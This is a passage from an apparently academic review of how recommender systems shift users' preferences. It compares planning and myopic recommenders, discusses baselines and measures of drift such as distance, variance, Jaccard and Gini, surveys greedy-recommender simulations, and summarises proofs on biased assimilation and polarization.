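A planner with a less accurate model of users does not necessarily cause less drift. Carroll and colleagues trained one planner directly on their simulated users and another on a model of those users learned from past slates and choices, then tested both on the simulated users. Total engagement was 7.49 for the first planner, 6.40 for the second, and 5.71 for the myopic recommender, so the second planner's lead over the myopic recommender was less than half the first's. Yet the items that users chose under the second planner suited their initial preferences less well, scoring −1.24 compared with −0.08 under the first.

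If its model is bad enough, a planner can also do worse than a recommender that doesn't plan. *Planning over Matrix-Factorization MDPs for Candidate Generation* (2026) compares planners with a static recommender on five sets of recorded user data. In one version of the test, planning one step ahead improved on the static recommender on all five, though searching further ahead added nothing useful on two of them. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, the static recommender was best on two of the five at finding items that users went on to consume. The paper attributes this to shifts in popularity and the catalogue that the planner's model of users did not capture. If a planner causes no extra drift in a simulation, the researcher should therefore check its predictions of how users change before concluding that it had nothing to gain.

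Both recommenders also need the same items and the same freedom to personalize. In Sprenger and colleagues' model, the planner can outperform the greedy recommender only because everyone must receive the same item. A greedy recommender that could choose separately for each user would match every opinion exactly and achieve the maximum engagement at every step.

A planner may get higher engagement than a myopic recommender by learning about users more efficiently, without changing their preferences. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* models user types with fixed tastes, and the recommender must infer each user's type. With suitable click probabilities, the best policy in this model can outperform the myopic policy by any given factor. Kasirzadeh and Evans' formal definition of exploiting user tampering suggests a way to separate learning about users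 from changing them. They ask whether the same training process would have produced different recommendations if recommendations could not affect preferences. A researcher can test this by training the same planner, with the same discount factor, on users whose preferences are frozen. In the two-state example, a planner trained on frozen users would show neutral users balanced items at every discount factor, so the original planner must favor extreme items because of their effect on users.

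Kasirzadeh and Evans' experiment did not include this control or a version of their Q-learner with a discount factor of 0. They compared the Q-learner with random recommendations and with the bandit-like baseline. The Q-learner had already trained on the population, whereas the baseline had to learn about each user from scratch in 30 steps. The baseline's ten random picks would also polarize some users by chance. The experiment shows that Q-learning found a polarizing strategy even though the baseline earned similar rewards, but not how much of the drift came from planning.

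Giving both recommenders equal training does not fully solve this problem. In the two-state example, a learner can quickly discover that extreme items lose 0.1 clicks, but it needs much more experience to discover that converted users are worth more later. A planner that stops training too early may therefore behave like a myopic recommender. It is safer to train both until their performance stops improving and to report how long each took.

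Carroll and colleagues' comparison comes closest to changing only the horizon. The two recommenders had different discount factors but the same training code, network, observations and six types of slate. However, Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to change preferences, so their result is good evidence that planning can increase drift, but not that it usually does.

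### When a myopic recommender starts to plan

A discount factor of 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Suppose an engineer runs two myopic recommenders on the users in the two-state example for 50 steps and keeps the one that gets more clicks. One estimates click rates correctly, while the other wrongly predicts that neutral users prefer extreme items and so always shows extreme items. The accurate recommender gets about 35 clicks per user and the inaccurate one about 43, because its error moves more users into the extreme state. The engineer therefore keeps the inaccurate recommender, which causes exactly as much drift as the planner. Any test of five steps or more would lead to the same choice.

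The timing of the reward can have a similar effect. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024), the recommender receives only clicks, not a model of how opinions change. But users' opinions settle before each new decision, and the objective depends on the settled opinions. The recommender therefore optimizes its effect on users without predicting a sequence of future steps.

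Krueger and colleagues studied what happens when a program, rather than an engineer, chooses among learners and adjusts their settings. The inner loop trains each learner on immediate results only. The outer loop, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, then slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it can directly select behaviour that improves later results.

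The first test used a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current step's score by 0.5 points and raises the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5, but defecting always scores higher on the current step, so a myopic learner should defect. Learners trained with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop almost always did. With population-based training, they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

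A prediction task gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for each was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increased the current error but made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners rarely did this under ordinary training but often did under population-based training with large populations.

Learners cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so being judged over several steps cannot be the only explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it is receiving the benefit when the outer loop compares scores. To test the two explanations separately, they used an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval without copying learners. This produced cooperation only when intervals were longer than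 one step.

To test the second explanation, the researchers used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. The learner could not see its previous move, which determined part of its reward. It usually repeated that move, so it mostly observed cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, and defection after defection, worth −0.5. This could make cooperation look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. The researchers had started it with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and had set its previous move to cooperation. Without that start, it always learned to defect, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not that it is common.

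Krueger and colleagues then applied population-based training to the toy news recommender. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users return more often if they like the top article. Twenty recommenders each served their own copy of the population, and every ten steps the outer loop compared how accurately they predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, the outer loop increased the drift in users' interests, made the recommenders accurate sooner, and changed the mix of users faster.

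Some of the extra drift could have come from faster learning rather than from selection for later reward, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more drift only above 60 percent accuracy, and with less drift at low accuracy. This supports their view that only fairly capable recommenders can exploit the incentive, but it does not completely separate the two explanations, because accuracy is partly a result of drift. The results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

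The researchers also tried to restore myopia with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner benefits from its actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its original level in both simple tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time with ten learners and one-step intervals. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on the drift caused by population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit that setting because the copies of the population grow apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

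## Choosing a baseline and a measure of drift

After matching the two recommenders, the researcher must choose a baseline and a measure of drift, and these choices can reverse a study's conclusion without any change in the simulated data. For example, a user who switches sides on an issue without becoming more extreme has drifted under a measure of position, but might not have under a measure of extremity. Similarly, when a population splits into camps whose members grow more alike, differences can grow between camps while shrinking within them.

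### What to measure against

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preference, u₀. After n steps, the distance from it is

√[(uₙ − u₀)·(uₙ − u₀)],

which for a single-number opinion is the size of the change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use this distance, with one entry for the user's interest in each item. They call a user's interests weakly degenerate if the distance keeps reaching new heights without limit, even if it falls back in between, and strongly degenerate if it grows without limit and stays large. Measuring only at the last step can therefore miss a large shift that has since reversed. The distance also combines changes across items. Interests in 100 items that each change by 0.1 give a distance of 1, and so does a change of 1 in a single item, so it helps to report the largest single change as well.

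*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who click less often once their opinion is more than a set tolerance from where it began.

Carroll and colleagues consider the initial preference a very crude baseline, because people's preferences change even without a recommender. A system that minimized distance from that baseline would try to keep its users as they were. Their ideal baseline is how preferences would evolve if users could see and process all the content themselves. Nobody can collect such data, so they approximate this baseline with randomly chosen slates and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

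Researchers using the random baseline should compare where the user ends up in each run, rather than how far the user moved. The user in the first section who started at 0.6 reached about 0.86 under the aligned recommender and 0.53 under random content. Subtracting the two distances from the start gives about 0.2, but the endpoints are 0.33 apart because random content moved the user in the opposite direction. The same problem arises when comparing planning and myopic recommenders. If one takes a user from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other takes the same user to 0.3, both have caused a drift of 0.3, but the user ends up in very different places. Since clicks are partly random, even two runs of the same recommender will end in different places, so researchers should average each user's endpoint over repeated runs before comparing.

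The third baseline is no recommender. In many models, users change only in response to recommended content, so removing the recommender freezes their preferences and makes this baseline identical to the initial one. The two differ only if the model has another source of content or change. Barlacchi and colleagues provide such a source by letting users choose from a personal list of 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent items from their own history and 20 percent unfamiliar ones.

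The results depend heavily on the baseline. After two simulated years, users who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption than those who didn't rely on them at all, especially in the music data. But compared with the start of the run, variety fell at every level of reliance, including zero, so the fall is not in itself evidence that recommendations narrow what people consume.

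### Rescoring engagement

Carroll and colleagues measure drift by asking how much the chosen items would have been worth to a user with baseline preferences. If xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ the user's preference and bₜ the baseline preference, their measure is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·bₜ],

where E denotes the expected value and the sum runs over all steps. For the initial baseline, bₜ is always u₀. For the random baseline, it is the preference the user would have had at that step under random slates, averaged over many possible random runs.

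Suppose a user's preferences for comedy and politics change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), a distance of about 0.28. A political clip is now worth 0.8 to the user, up from 0.6, so choosing one adds 0.2 to D. Choosing a comedy clip subtracts 0.2. If the user chooses equal numbers of each, D is zero even though the preferences have changed. D is therefore useful for detecting whether users have come to value their choices more highly, but a low value does not show that their preferences stayed the same. D also grows with the length of the run, so comparing runs of different lengths requires a per-step average.

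Researchers can also report the second term, xₜ·bₜ, on its own. This is engagement rescored under baseline preferences, and it can be low simply because the recommender offers poor items. Carroll and colleagues trained the two planners described earlier to maximize engagement alone. These planners scored −0.08 and −1.24 under initial preferences, but D was about 7.6 for both.

### Why random recommendations are not neutral

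Under some update rules, preferences become more extreme whichever recommender chooses the content. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user's interest in an item changes by a fixed step after each showing. If a click raises interest by 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by 0.01, a user with an interest of 1, who clicks about 73 percent of the time, gains about 0.005 per showing on average. A user with an interest of −1 loses the same amount. A random recommender shows any one item less often than a recommender that keeps repeating it, which slows this process but does not stop it.

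Biased assimilation can also polarize users who see random content. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* that if everyone in an evenly spread population sees the same sequence of uniformly random items, the population splits into two equal camps with opposite, constantly moving opinions. As Dean and Morgenstern point out, that setting has no personalization. If each user received a separate random sequence, an evenly spread population would stay evenly spread, because no direction is favored and users' opinions move independently. Researchers who use a random baseline therefore need to state whether all users see the same random items.

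Random content can also make users more moderate. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1 and who receives articles at position −1 or +1. The update rule has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen rule given earlier, with weight α on the initial opinion and γ on the article's position. In one of the paper's simulations, α and γ are both 0.15 and the initial opinion is 0.3. The positions of random articles average 0, so the reader's opinion settles around 0.15. If the recommender shows +1 articles 95 percent of the time, the opinion settles around 0.6. The drift is then 0.3 from the initial opinion and 0.45 from the random baseline.

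Rossi and colleagues call the difference from the random baseline opinion distortion. Its size is

(1 − 2ε)γ/(α + γ),

where ε is the share of articles with the less favored position. The reader's initial opinion does not appear in the formula, because it affects both runs equally.

The random baseline also depends on the catalogue. If 70 percent of the articles in this example had position +1, random selection would raise the reader's preference to 0.35 instead of lowering it to 0.15. Researchers should therefore report how far the random run moves users from their initial preferences, as they would for any other recommender.

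### Extremity and spread

On an opinion scale centered at 0, extremity is the absolute value of the opinion. Rossi and colleagues compare the extremity of a reader's initial opinion with that of the reader's average opinion over the run. They use the average because the opinion keeps fluctuating as new articles arrive. This measure can't detect a change of side. For example, their recommender sometimes settles on −1 articles for a reader who starts at 0.3, and the opinion then averages about −0.3. The reader has moved about 0.6, but extremity is roughly unchanged.

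Variance measures the spread of opinions across users. Suppose four users start with opinions of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and end at −1, −1, 1 and 1. The variance rises from 0.2 to 1, so the population has polarized. But the two users on each side began 0.4 apart and now agree completely, so each side has become homogeneous. Two researchers could therefore correctly describe the same outcome, one as polarization and the other as homogenization.

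Splitting the variance into a part between the camps and a part within them shows both changes. When users are grouped by their starting side, the initial variance of 0.2 is made up of 0.16 between the camps and 0.04 within them. At the end, all of the variance is between the camps. The table compares this outcome with two others, one where everyone ends at 1 and one where the users trade places and end at 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6.

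| Measure | Start | Two camps | Everyone at 1 | Traded places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from initial opinion | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average extremity | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Variance within starting camps | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When every user swaps opinions with someone on the opposite side, the measures of extremity and spread return to their starting values. Only the distance between each user's current and initial opinions shows the drift.

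*Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2021) defines a population with unit-length preference vectors as polarized if any two users' vectors are identical or exact opposites. This definition counts complete agreement as polarization. The average cosine between different users' vectors distinguishes agreement from a split, since it is 1 when everyone agrees and close to 0 when a large population splits into two equal, opposite camps. An average near 0 can also come from a widely scattered population, so researchers should average the absolute values of the cosines too, which gives 1 only if every pair of vectors is identical or opposite.

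### When consumption changes but preferences do not

Suppose a user clicks on items in category A with probability 0.6 and items in category B with probability 0.4, and these probabilities never change. If the feed is half A and half B, 60 percent of the user's clicks go to A. If the recommender raises A's share of the feed to 80 percent, A's share of clicks becomes

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.48/0.56,

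or about 86 percent. Anyone looking only at the clicks might conclude that the user had developed a much stronger taste for A.

The opposite error is also possible. If the probability of clicking on A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while A's share of the feed rises from one half to two thirds, A still gets 60 percent of the clicks, even though the user's interest in it has halved. In both examples, dividing clicks by showings within each category recovers the correct probabilities. With more complicated choice models, researchers can show each user the same test slate before and after the run, with preference updates switched off.

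Some research treats consumption as the opinion itself. According to Rossi and colleagues, this work measures a user's opinion by the share of owned items that have a certain attribute. By that definition, the user whose clicks on A rose to 86 percent would have become more extreme. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) takes this approach with three recommendation algorithms and finds that one always polarizes and the other two do so only if users are biased, so even with this measure, the result depends on the user model.

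Recommendations and consumption can change even when users' preferences do not. In Yao and colleagues' study, some simulated users had no preferences. They picked at random from each slate and approved of everything they picked, so their tastes could not have caused the shifts in the popularity of the items they received. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates bias in recommendations, which can occur with static preferences, from shifts in the preferences themselves. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), simulated users choose items based partly on a signal from the recommender, so changing that signal can change what they consume while their tastes stay the same.

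Measures of recommended content are one step further from preferences. One measure in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) is the change in the ratio of personalized to random videos. It tracks what the platform recommends, which can change before a person's tastes do.

Barlacchi and colleagues use the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users' consumption is. The index is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one has consumed. It ignores how often they consumed each item, so two users who have each consumed only A and B score 1 even if one chose A 99 percent of the time and the other chose B 99 percent of the time.

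For narrowness within a user, they use the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly consumption is divided among items:

G = Σ Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄).

Here wᵢ is the number of times the user has consumed item i, d is the number of different items consumed, w̄ is the average count, and the double sum covers every pair of items. A higher value means more uneven consumption. Because the formula leaves out items the user has never consumed, someone who always picks the same item scores 0, the same as someone who consumes 100 items equally often. Calculating the coefficient over the whole catalogue avoids this problem.

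The coefficient can also change over time without any change in taste. A user who always has a 90 percent chance of choosing A and a 10 percent chance of choosing B scores 0 after the first choice, because the history contains only one item. As the history grows, the score approaches 0.4. Comparing periods with similar numbers of choices avoids much of this distortion.

Researchers can measure whether tastes themselves have narrowed by calculating each user's choice probabilities from a slate with equal shares of every category, then taking the Gini coefficient of those probabilities.

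| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How far did each user's preference move? | Distance from the initial preference |
| How much of the change depends on the recommender? | Distance between the same user's average endpoints under that recommender and under the random or no-recommender baseline |
| Do users value their chosen items more than they would have under baseline preferences? | D |
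| Did opinions become more extreme? | Average absolute opinion |
| Did the population split into camps? | Variance between and within camps |
| Did users' tastes become more alike? | Average cosine between users' preferences |
| Did users consume more of the same items? | Average Jaccard index |
| Did each user's tastes narrow? | Gini coefficient of choice probabilities from an even slate |
| Did each user's consumption narrow? | Gini coefficient of consumption over the whole catalogue |

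## What greedy recommenders do to simulated populations

In most published simulations, greedy recommenders make users more alike in what they consume. Few of these studies show that users' preferences have changed, because the simulated users have fixed tastes or no separate taste variable. Greedy ranking by predicted engagement is the basic strategy of modern systems, according to De Pasquale and colleagues.

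### Fixed tastes, converging consumption

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive at each step, and every user picks one item that they have not picked before. They choose the item with the highest value of

(known value to the user) × n^(−0.8),

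where n is the item's place in the recommended list. For a user to prefer it to the item in first place, the item in second place must be worth at least 1.7 times as much to that user, and the item in tenth place 6.3 times as much. The recommender can therefore change what people consume just by reordering the list.

Chaney and colleagues tested four standard recommenders, which used popularity, item content, patterns in past choices and the choices of friends. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal recommender that ranked items by their true value to each user. The ideal recommender is a useful baseline because people with similar tastes would consume similar items even with perfect recommendations.

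The researchers ran each recommender on two schedules. In the first, they trained it once after 50 steps and ran it for another 50. In the second, they trained it after ten steps and retrained it at each of the remaining 90. (The paper also gives the run length as 1,000 steps, which does not match these schedules.) The second schedule has more training and more steps with recommendations, so comparing each recommender with the ideal one on the same schedule is safer than comparing the schedules directly.

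Averaging over ten runs, Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop made users behave more like both the population as a whole and their nearest neighbors. More rounds of training strengthened the effect. In Lucherini and colleagues' summary, behavior became more uniform than it would have been if everyone had received the items that best matched their preferences. The users who became most like others also tended to get less value from what they consumed.

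Users' choices can become more alike without any change in taste because the recommender learns from choices it has influenced. Suppose two users with different tastes both pick an item because it is at the top of their lists. The recommender treats the shared choice as evidence of shared taste and shows each user more of what the other has picked. Their records then overlap more, and the next round of training makes their lists even more similar.

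In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated retraining, starting with about a million real ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They trained three recommenders: one that suggests what similar users liked, one that learns a personal ranking, and one that shows everyone the most popular films they have not seen. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users picked from their lists, with films near the top more likely to be picked, and the researchers added the choices to the data and retrained the recommenders.

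Under all three recommenders, the recommended films became more popular on average, and each user's mix of genres moved further from its starting point. The average genre mixes of men and women also converged. Men had given three quarters of the original ratings, so popular films mostly reflected their choices, and women's profiles moved toward the initial population average while men's moved slightly away from it.

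Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for the growth in popularity. If each round adds K ratings to a dataset of size |D|, and the newly chosen items are on average θ ratings more popular than those already in the data, the average popularity rises by

Kθ / (|D| + K).

With a million ratings, 6,040 new ones and a θ of 500, one round raises the average by about 3. The formula assumes that the recommender favors popular items, so it explains how this bias accumulates but not why it exists.

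The convergence between men and women does not by itself show homogenization, because the averages of two groups can move closer while the individuals within each group grow further apart. The simulated users also choose only by position in the list, so a woman who dislikes action films is as likely to pick one from the top of her list as a woman who loves them. Mansoury and colleagues state that the change is in how the system represents users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

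A simulation from the University of Klagenfurt gives users even less influence over the result. In a 2026 workshop paper, *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach tested nine recommenders on four datasets of films, music and product reviews. At each of 50 steps, they retrained the recommender and gave every user a list of 30 items, and the user picked one at random. Users' tastes could affect later choices only through the data the recommender had learned from.

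Recommendations became more concentrated on a few items under almost every recommender. The exception was NeuMF, a neural network, which steadily increased diversity on the smallest film dataset. A graph-based method called RP3β also increased diversity at first on the Epinions product reviews, but diversity then slowly fell. Popularity necessarily rises as ratings accumulate, so Holzleitner and colleagues calculated how fast it would rise with random recommendations. On Epinions, random recommendations would add about one rating per item at each step, but the popularity of the recommended items rose markedly faster.

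The researchers also tested whether reordering each list to include less popular items would counteract this trend. On the larger film dataset, it reduced popularity bias throughout the run, but only when they gave the reordering a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 out of 1. On Epinions, it often had little effect.

Descriptions of this research can make changes in consumption sound like changes in preferences. Barlacchi and colleagues write that Mansoury and colleagues formalize how exposure shapes preferences, but Mansoury and colleagues' own paper doesn't go that far. The subtitle of *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) refers to a framework for studying effects on user preferences, while Barlacchi and colleagues describe the paper's focus as drift in behavioral patterns and biases.

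### More variety for each shopper, less across the shop

A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while reducing variety across the whole population. Suppose one shopper buys coffee eight times and tea twice, and another buys soap eight times and shampoo twice. A recommender then persuades both to buy coffee five times and soap five times. Each shopper now divides purchases evenly, so each shopper's Gini coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0. But all the sales now go to two of the four products, so the coefficient for the shop rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

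Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern with Amazon purchase records from 2,191 people, covering 1,561 product categories. They simulated two years of shopping with seven recommenders, each retrained monthly, and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11 percent under LightGCN, a recommender based on the network of users and purchases, and by 35 percent under NeuMF. Collective diversity fell under most recommenders, by up to 28 percent under LightGCN.

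The two recommenders had opposite effects on how similar users' purchases were. Average overlap was 110 percent higher at full adoption than at zero adoption under LightGCN, but 33 percent lower under NeuMF. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so everyone chose from the same list. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, increased purchases across the whole catalogue, so accurate greedy recommendations don't necessarily make people more alike.

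Even under NeuMF, where variety increased, the growth in niche-category purchases came mostly from people who had already bought from those categories. The 10 percent of users who bought the least showed almost no change in individual diversity under either recommender.

In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues extended the simulation to music and examined changes over time. Individual diversity fell during the run at every adoption rate, so the 2025 result compares users who relied more or less on recommendations and does not show that their consumption became more varied over time. The rule for independent choices probably explains the decline at zero adoption. Under that rule, four fifths of the items a user considers are already popular with that user or with everyone, so past choices reinforce themselves even without a recommender.

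The same recommenders also had different effects on shopping and music. In the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users when adoption rose from 0 to 1. Under one of them, SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95. In the music data, from the listening site Last.fm, overlap increased by at most 15 percent and fell slightly under ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparser music data, which had 366 listeners spread over 9,254 artists, compared with 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 product categories in the Amazon data.

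A 2020 simulation by Zhang and colleagues, as described by Holzleitner and colleagues, instead found that greater reliance on recommendations made consumption less diverse. Like the other studies described so far, the Barlacchi simulations measure consumption. They score independent choices by combining an item's popularity with the user's purchase history and random noise, and they have no separate variable for the user's underlying taste.

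### Why camps separate and their members converge

Opinions themselves change in the simulation by Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*. Users' opinions depend on their friends, the content they see and their own initial opinions, following an extended version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. For one topic and a user without friends, weights within the paper's ranges give

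new x = 0.48x + 0.32c + 0.2x₀,

where x is the user's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, c is the opinion of the recommended creator, and x₀ is the user's initial opinion.

Suppose there are two creators, at −0.5 and 0.5, and three users, who start at −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Engagement is highest when the creator is close to the user's opinion, so a greedy recommender shows the first user the creator at −0.5 and the others the creator at 0.5. After one step, the users are at about −0.23, 0.23 and 0.43. The first two users started 0.2 apart but saw opposite content, so the distance between them has more than doubled. The second and third users saw the same content, and the distance between them has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2.

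Each user is now even closer to the creator they just saw, so the recommender makes the same recommendations again. The users eventually settle at about −0.35, 0.35 and 0.46. The recommender has polarized the population and made one camp more uniform.

Schüepp and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for users without friends, creators who never change their opinions, and a recommender that shows one creator at a time. Each user keeps seeing the same creator and never moves further from that creator's opinion.

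They then simulated 600 users and 50 creators, with two topics and an average of 11 social connections per user. Creators also adjusted their opinions toward those of their audiences. The greedy recommender offered each user the five creators whose opinions were closest to the user's own. The "socially aware" recommender offered the five closest to the average opinion of the user and everyone within d steps in the social network. The researchers measured clustering with the silhouette coefficient, which is high when users' opinions are much closer to those in their own cluster than to those in the nearest other cluster.

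Greedy recommendation produced distinct clusters around creators that became more pronounced over time. With d = 3, clustering was much weaker, and the match between users and content remained good. With d = 6, clustering was also weak, but the match was much worse. The experiments did not include a random recommender or a run without recommendations. They therefore show that greedy recommendation causes more clustering than the socially aware version, but not how much clustering it adds to what would occur without it.

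A second experiment used the real social connections of 4,039 Facebook users, with invented opinions and 120 invented creators. Schüepp and colleagues compared the greedy recommender with the d = 3 version after 20 steps. They had divided the users into 34 communities and given members of each community similar initial opinions, which could explain some of the clustering in the final opinions.

### What decides whether users polarize or become alike

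Small changes to the three-user example can turn polarization into agreement or prevent drift altogether. The table shows where the users settle under the greedy recommender in several versions. In the third version, the recommender supplies half of what users see and the rest has an average opinion of 0. In the last version, the first two users are friends, and each shifts half of the recommender's weight to the other.

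| Setting | User starting at −0.1 | User starting at 0.1 | User starting at 0.4 | Distance between first two | Distance between last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators at −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Same creators, but they adapt to their audiences | −0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Half of content comes from elsewhere | −0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| One creator at 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
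| A creator at each user's opinion | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Creators at −0.5 and 0.5, first two users are friends | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The supply of items matters most in this example. With one creator, everyone sees the same content and becomes more alike. With two, users on opposite sides move apart. If every user has a perfectly matching creator, greedy recommendations leave all opinions unchanged. A simulation with few items can therefore produce strong polarization or homogenization that a larger catalogue would prevent, provided the recommender uses the whole catalogue. LightGCN did not, since its users had over 1,500 product categories available but received recommendations from only 20.

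In the table, content from outside the recommender reduces polarization because its average opinion is moderate. Outside content could increase polarization if users looked for content that matched their existing opinions. Users' independent choices are therefore not a neutral baseline, and researchers need to report both how often users make them and what they choose.

Exploration can moderate opinions or move people into another camp, depending on when it happens. Suppose the recommender with creators at −0.5 and 0.5 randomly shows the user at 0.1 the creator at −0.5 once, at the start. The user's opinion falls to about −0.09. That creator is now closer, so the greedy recommender keeps showing it, and the user settles at about −0.27. If the same recommendation comes after the user has settled at 0.35, it moves them only to about 0.03, and the recommender then brings them back to 0.35.

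In Schüepp and colleagues' simulation, the number of creators offered to each user affected how much variety they saw. Shorter lists led to more clusters, and with only one creator per list opinions stopped changing after about 20 steps. The silhouette score was low in that case despite the greater number of clusters, so a researcher using only this score could conclude that the shortest list caused the least clustering.

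Friendships can reduce polarization if they connect people in different camps. In the table, a friendship between the first two users reduces their final distance from 0.69 to 0.29. Part of this reduction comes from giving the recommender less weight. If the users gave that weight to their own current opinions instead of to each other, they would settle 0.56 apart. The rest of the reduction comes from their influence on each other.

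The evidence from Schüepp and colleagues has the same issue. When they increased the average number of connections from 11 to 21, clustering fell even under the greedy recommender. But the weights on a user's own opinion, friends and recommended content must add up to 1, so extra friends can leave less weight for recommendations. If we take the midpoints of the paper's ranges and scale all the weights equally, the recommender's share would fall from about 32 to 26 percent. A researcher could isolate the effect of friendships by holding the recommender's share constant and taking the friends' extra weight from the user's own opinion.

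Schüepp and colleagues made friendships much more likely between users with similar opinions. Two users whose opinions are 0.2 apart have about a 70 percent chance of being connected, while two who are 1 apart have about a 0.01 percent chance. Opinions therefore have to spread between distant camps through chains of intermediate users, and friends within a camp can make it more uniform without bringing it closer to the others.

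Recommendations can also change who is connected to whom. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) simulates users who form connections after encountering one another's content. The users follow hand-written rules instead of being played by language models, so that one setting can be varied at a time. These rules change users' satisfaction and connections but not their topic preferences. In a population of 100, starting recommendations at step 10 instead of step 40 changed the tendency of users' contacts to be connected to one another by about 10 percent. With 5,000 users, the difference was 6 percent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the earlier start increased or decreased this tendency, so the results are evidence that timing matters, but not that starting early or late is better.

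The anchor to initial opinions, which limits drift in any Friedkin-Johnsen model, also keeps members of the same camp from converging on a single opinion. Without it, every user in the first row of the table would end up at exactly −0.5 or 0.5.

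## Mathematical results where preferences reinforce themselves

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the settings a researcher tried in a simulation, so researchers can use proofs to predict what a simulation should do or to check its code. Many of the proofs about preference drift concern users who come to like an item more because they already like it. In these models, preferences usually move to an extreme. Which extreme they reach depends on whether users share the same content, what the catalogue contains and how users react to items they dislike.

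### Shared content and two poles

The split that Hązła and colleagues found under shared random content follows from a more general theorem. Under biased assimilation, any two users who see the same uniformly random items end up in complete agreement or complete opposition. This holds for any starting preferences, any fixed step size and two or more topics.

The proof follows the angle between two users' preference vectors, which is 0 degrees for complete agreement and 180 degrees for exact opposites. The next random item may raise or lower the angle but doesn't change it on average. A quantity that behaves this way and can't leave a fixed range must eventually settle. The angle must settle at 0 or 180 degrees, because at every angle in between there is a real chance of another sizeable move.

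Since the average angle never changes, the probability that two users end up as opposites is their starting angle divided by 180 degrees. Two users who start 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5) become opposites one time in three, and two who start 10 degrees apart become opposites one time in 18. A population that starts in broad agreement therefore mostly stays together instead of splitting in half.

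The result depends on users moving away from what they dislike. Under mere exposure, everyone moves toward each item, so the same random content would bring users to agreement instead of splitting them into two groups. Each shared item shrinks the difference between any two users by the same fraction. With a step of 0.1 and no rescaling, 20 shared items reduce the difference to 12 percent of its starting size, whatever the items are.

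Hązła and colleagues' rule also gives an item and its exact opposite the same effect. They concede that this might look cynical about human nature, but they cite a 2018 social media experiment in which people who followed accounts with opposing views often became more extreme. They also acknowledge research in which exposure to conflicting views reduced polarization, a result their model cannot reproduce.

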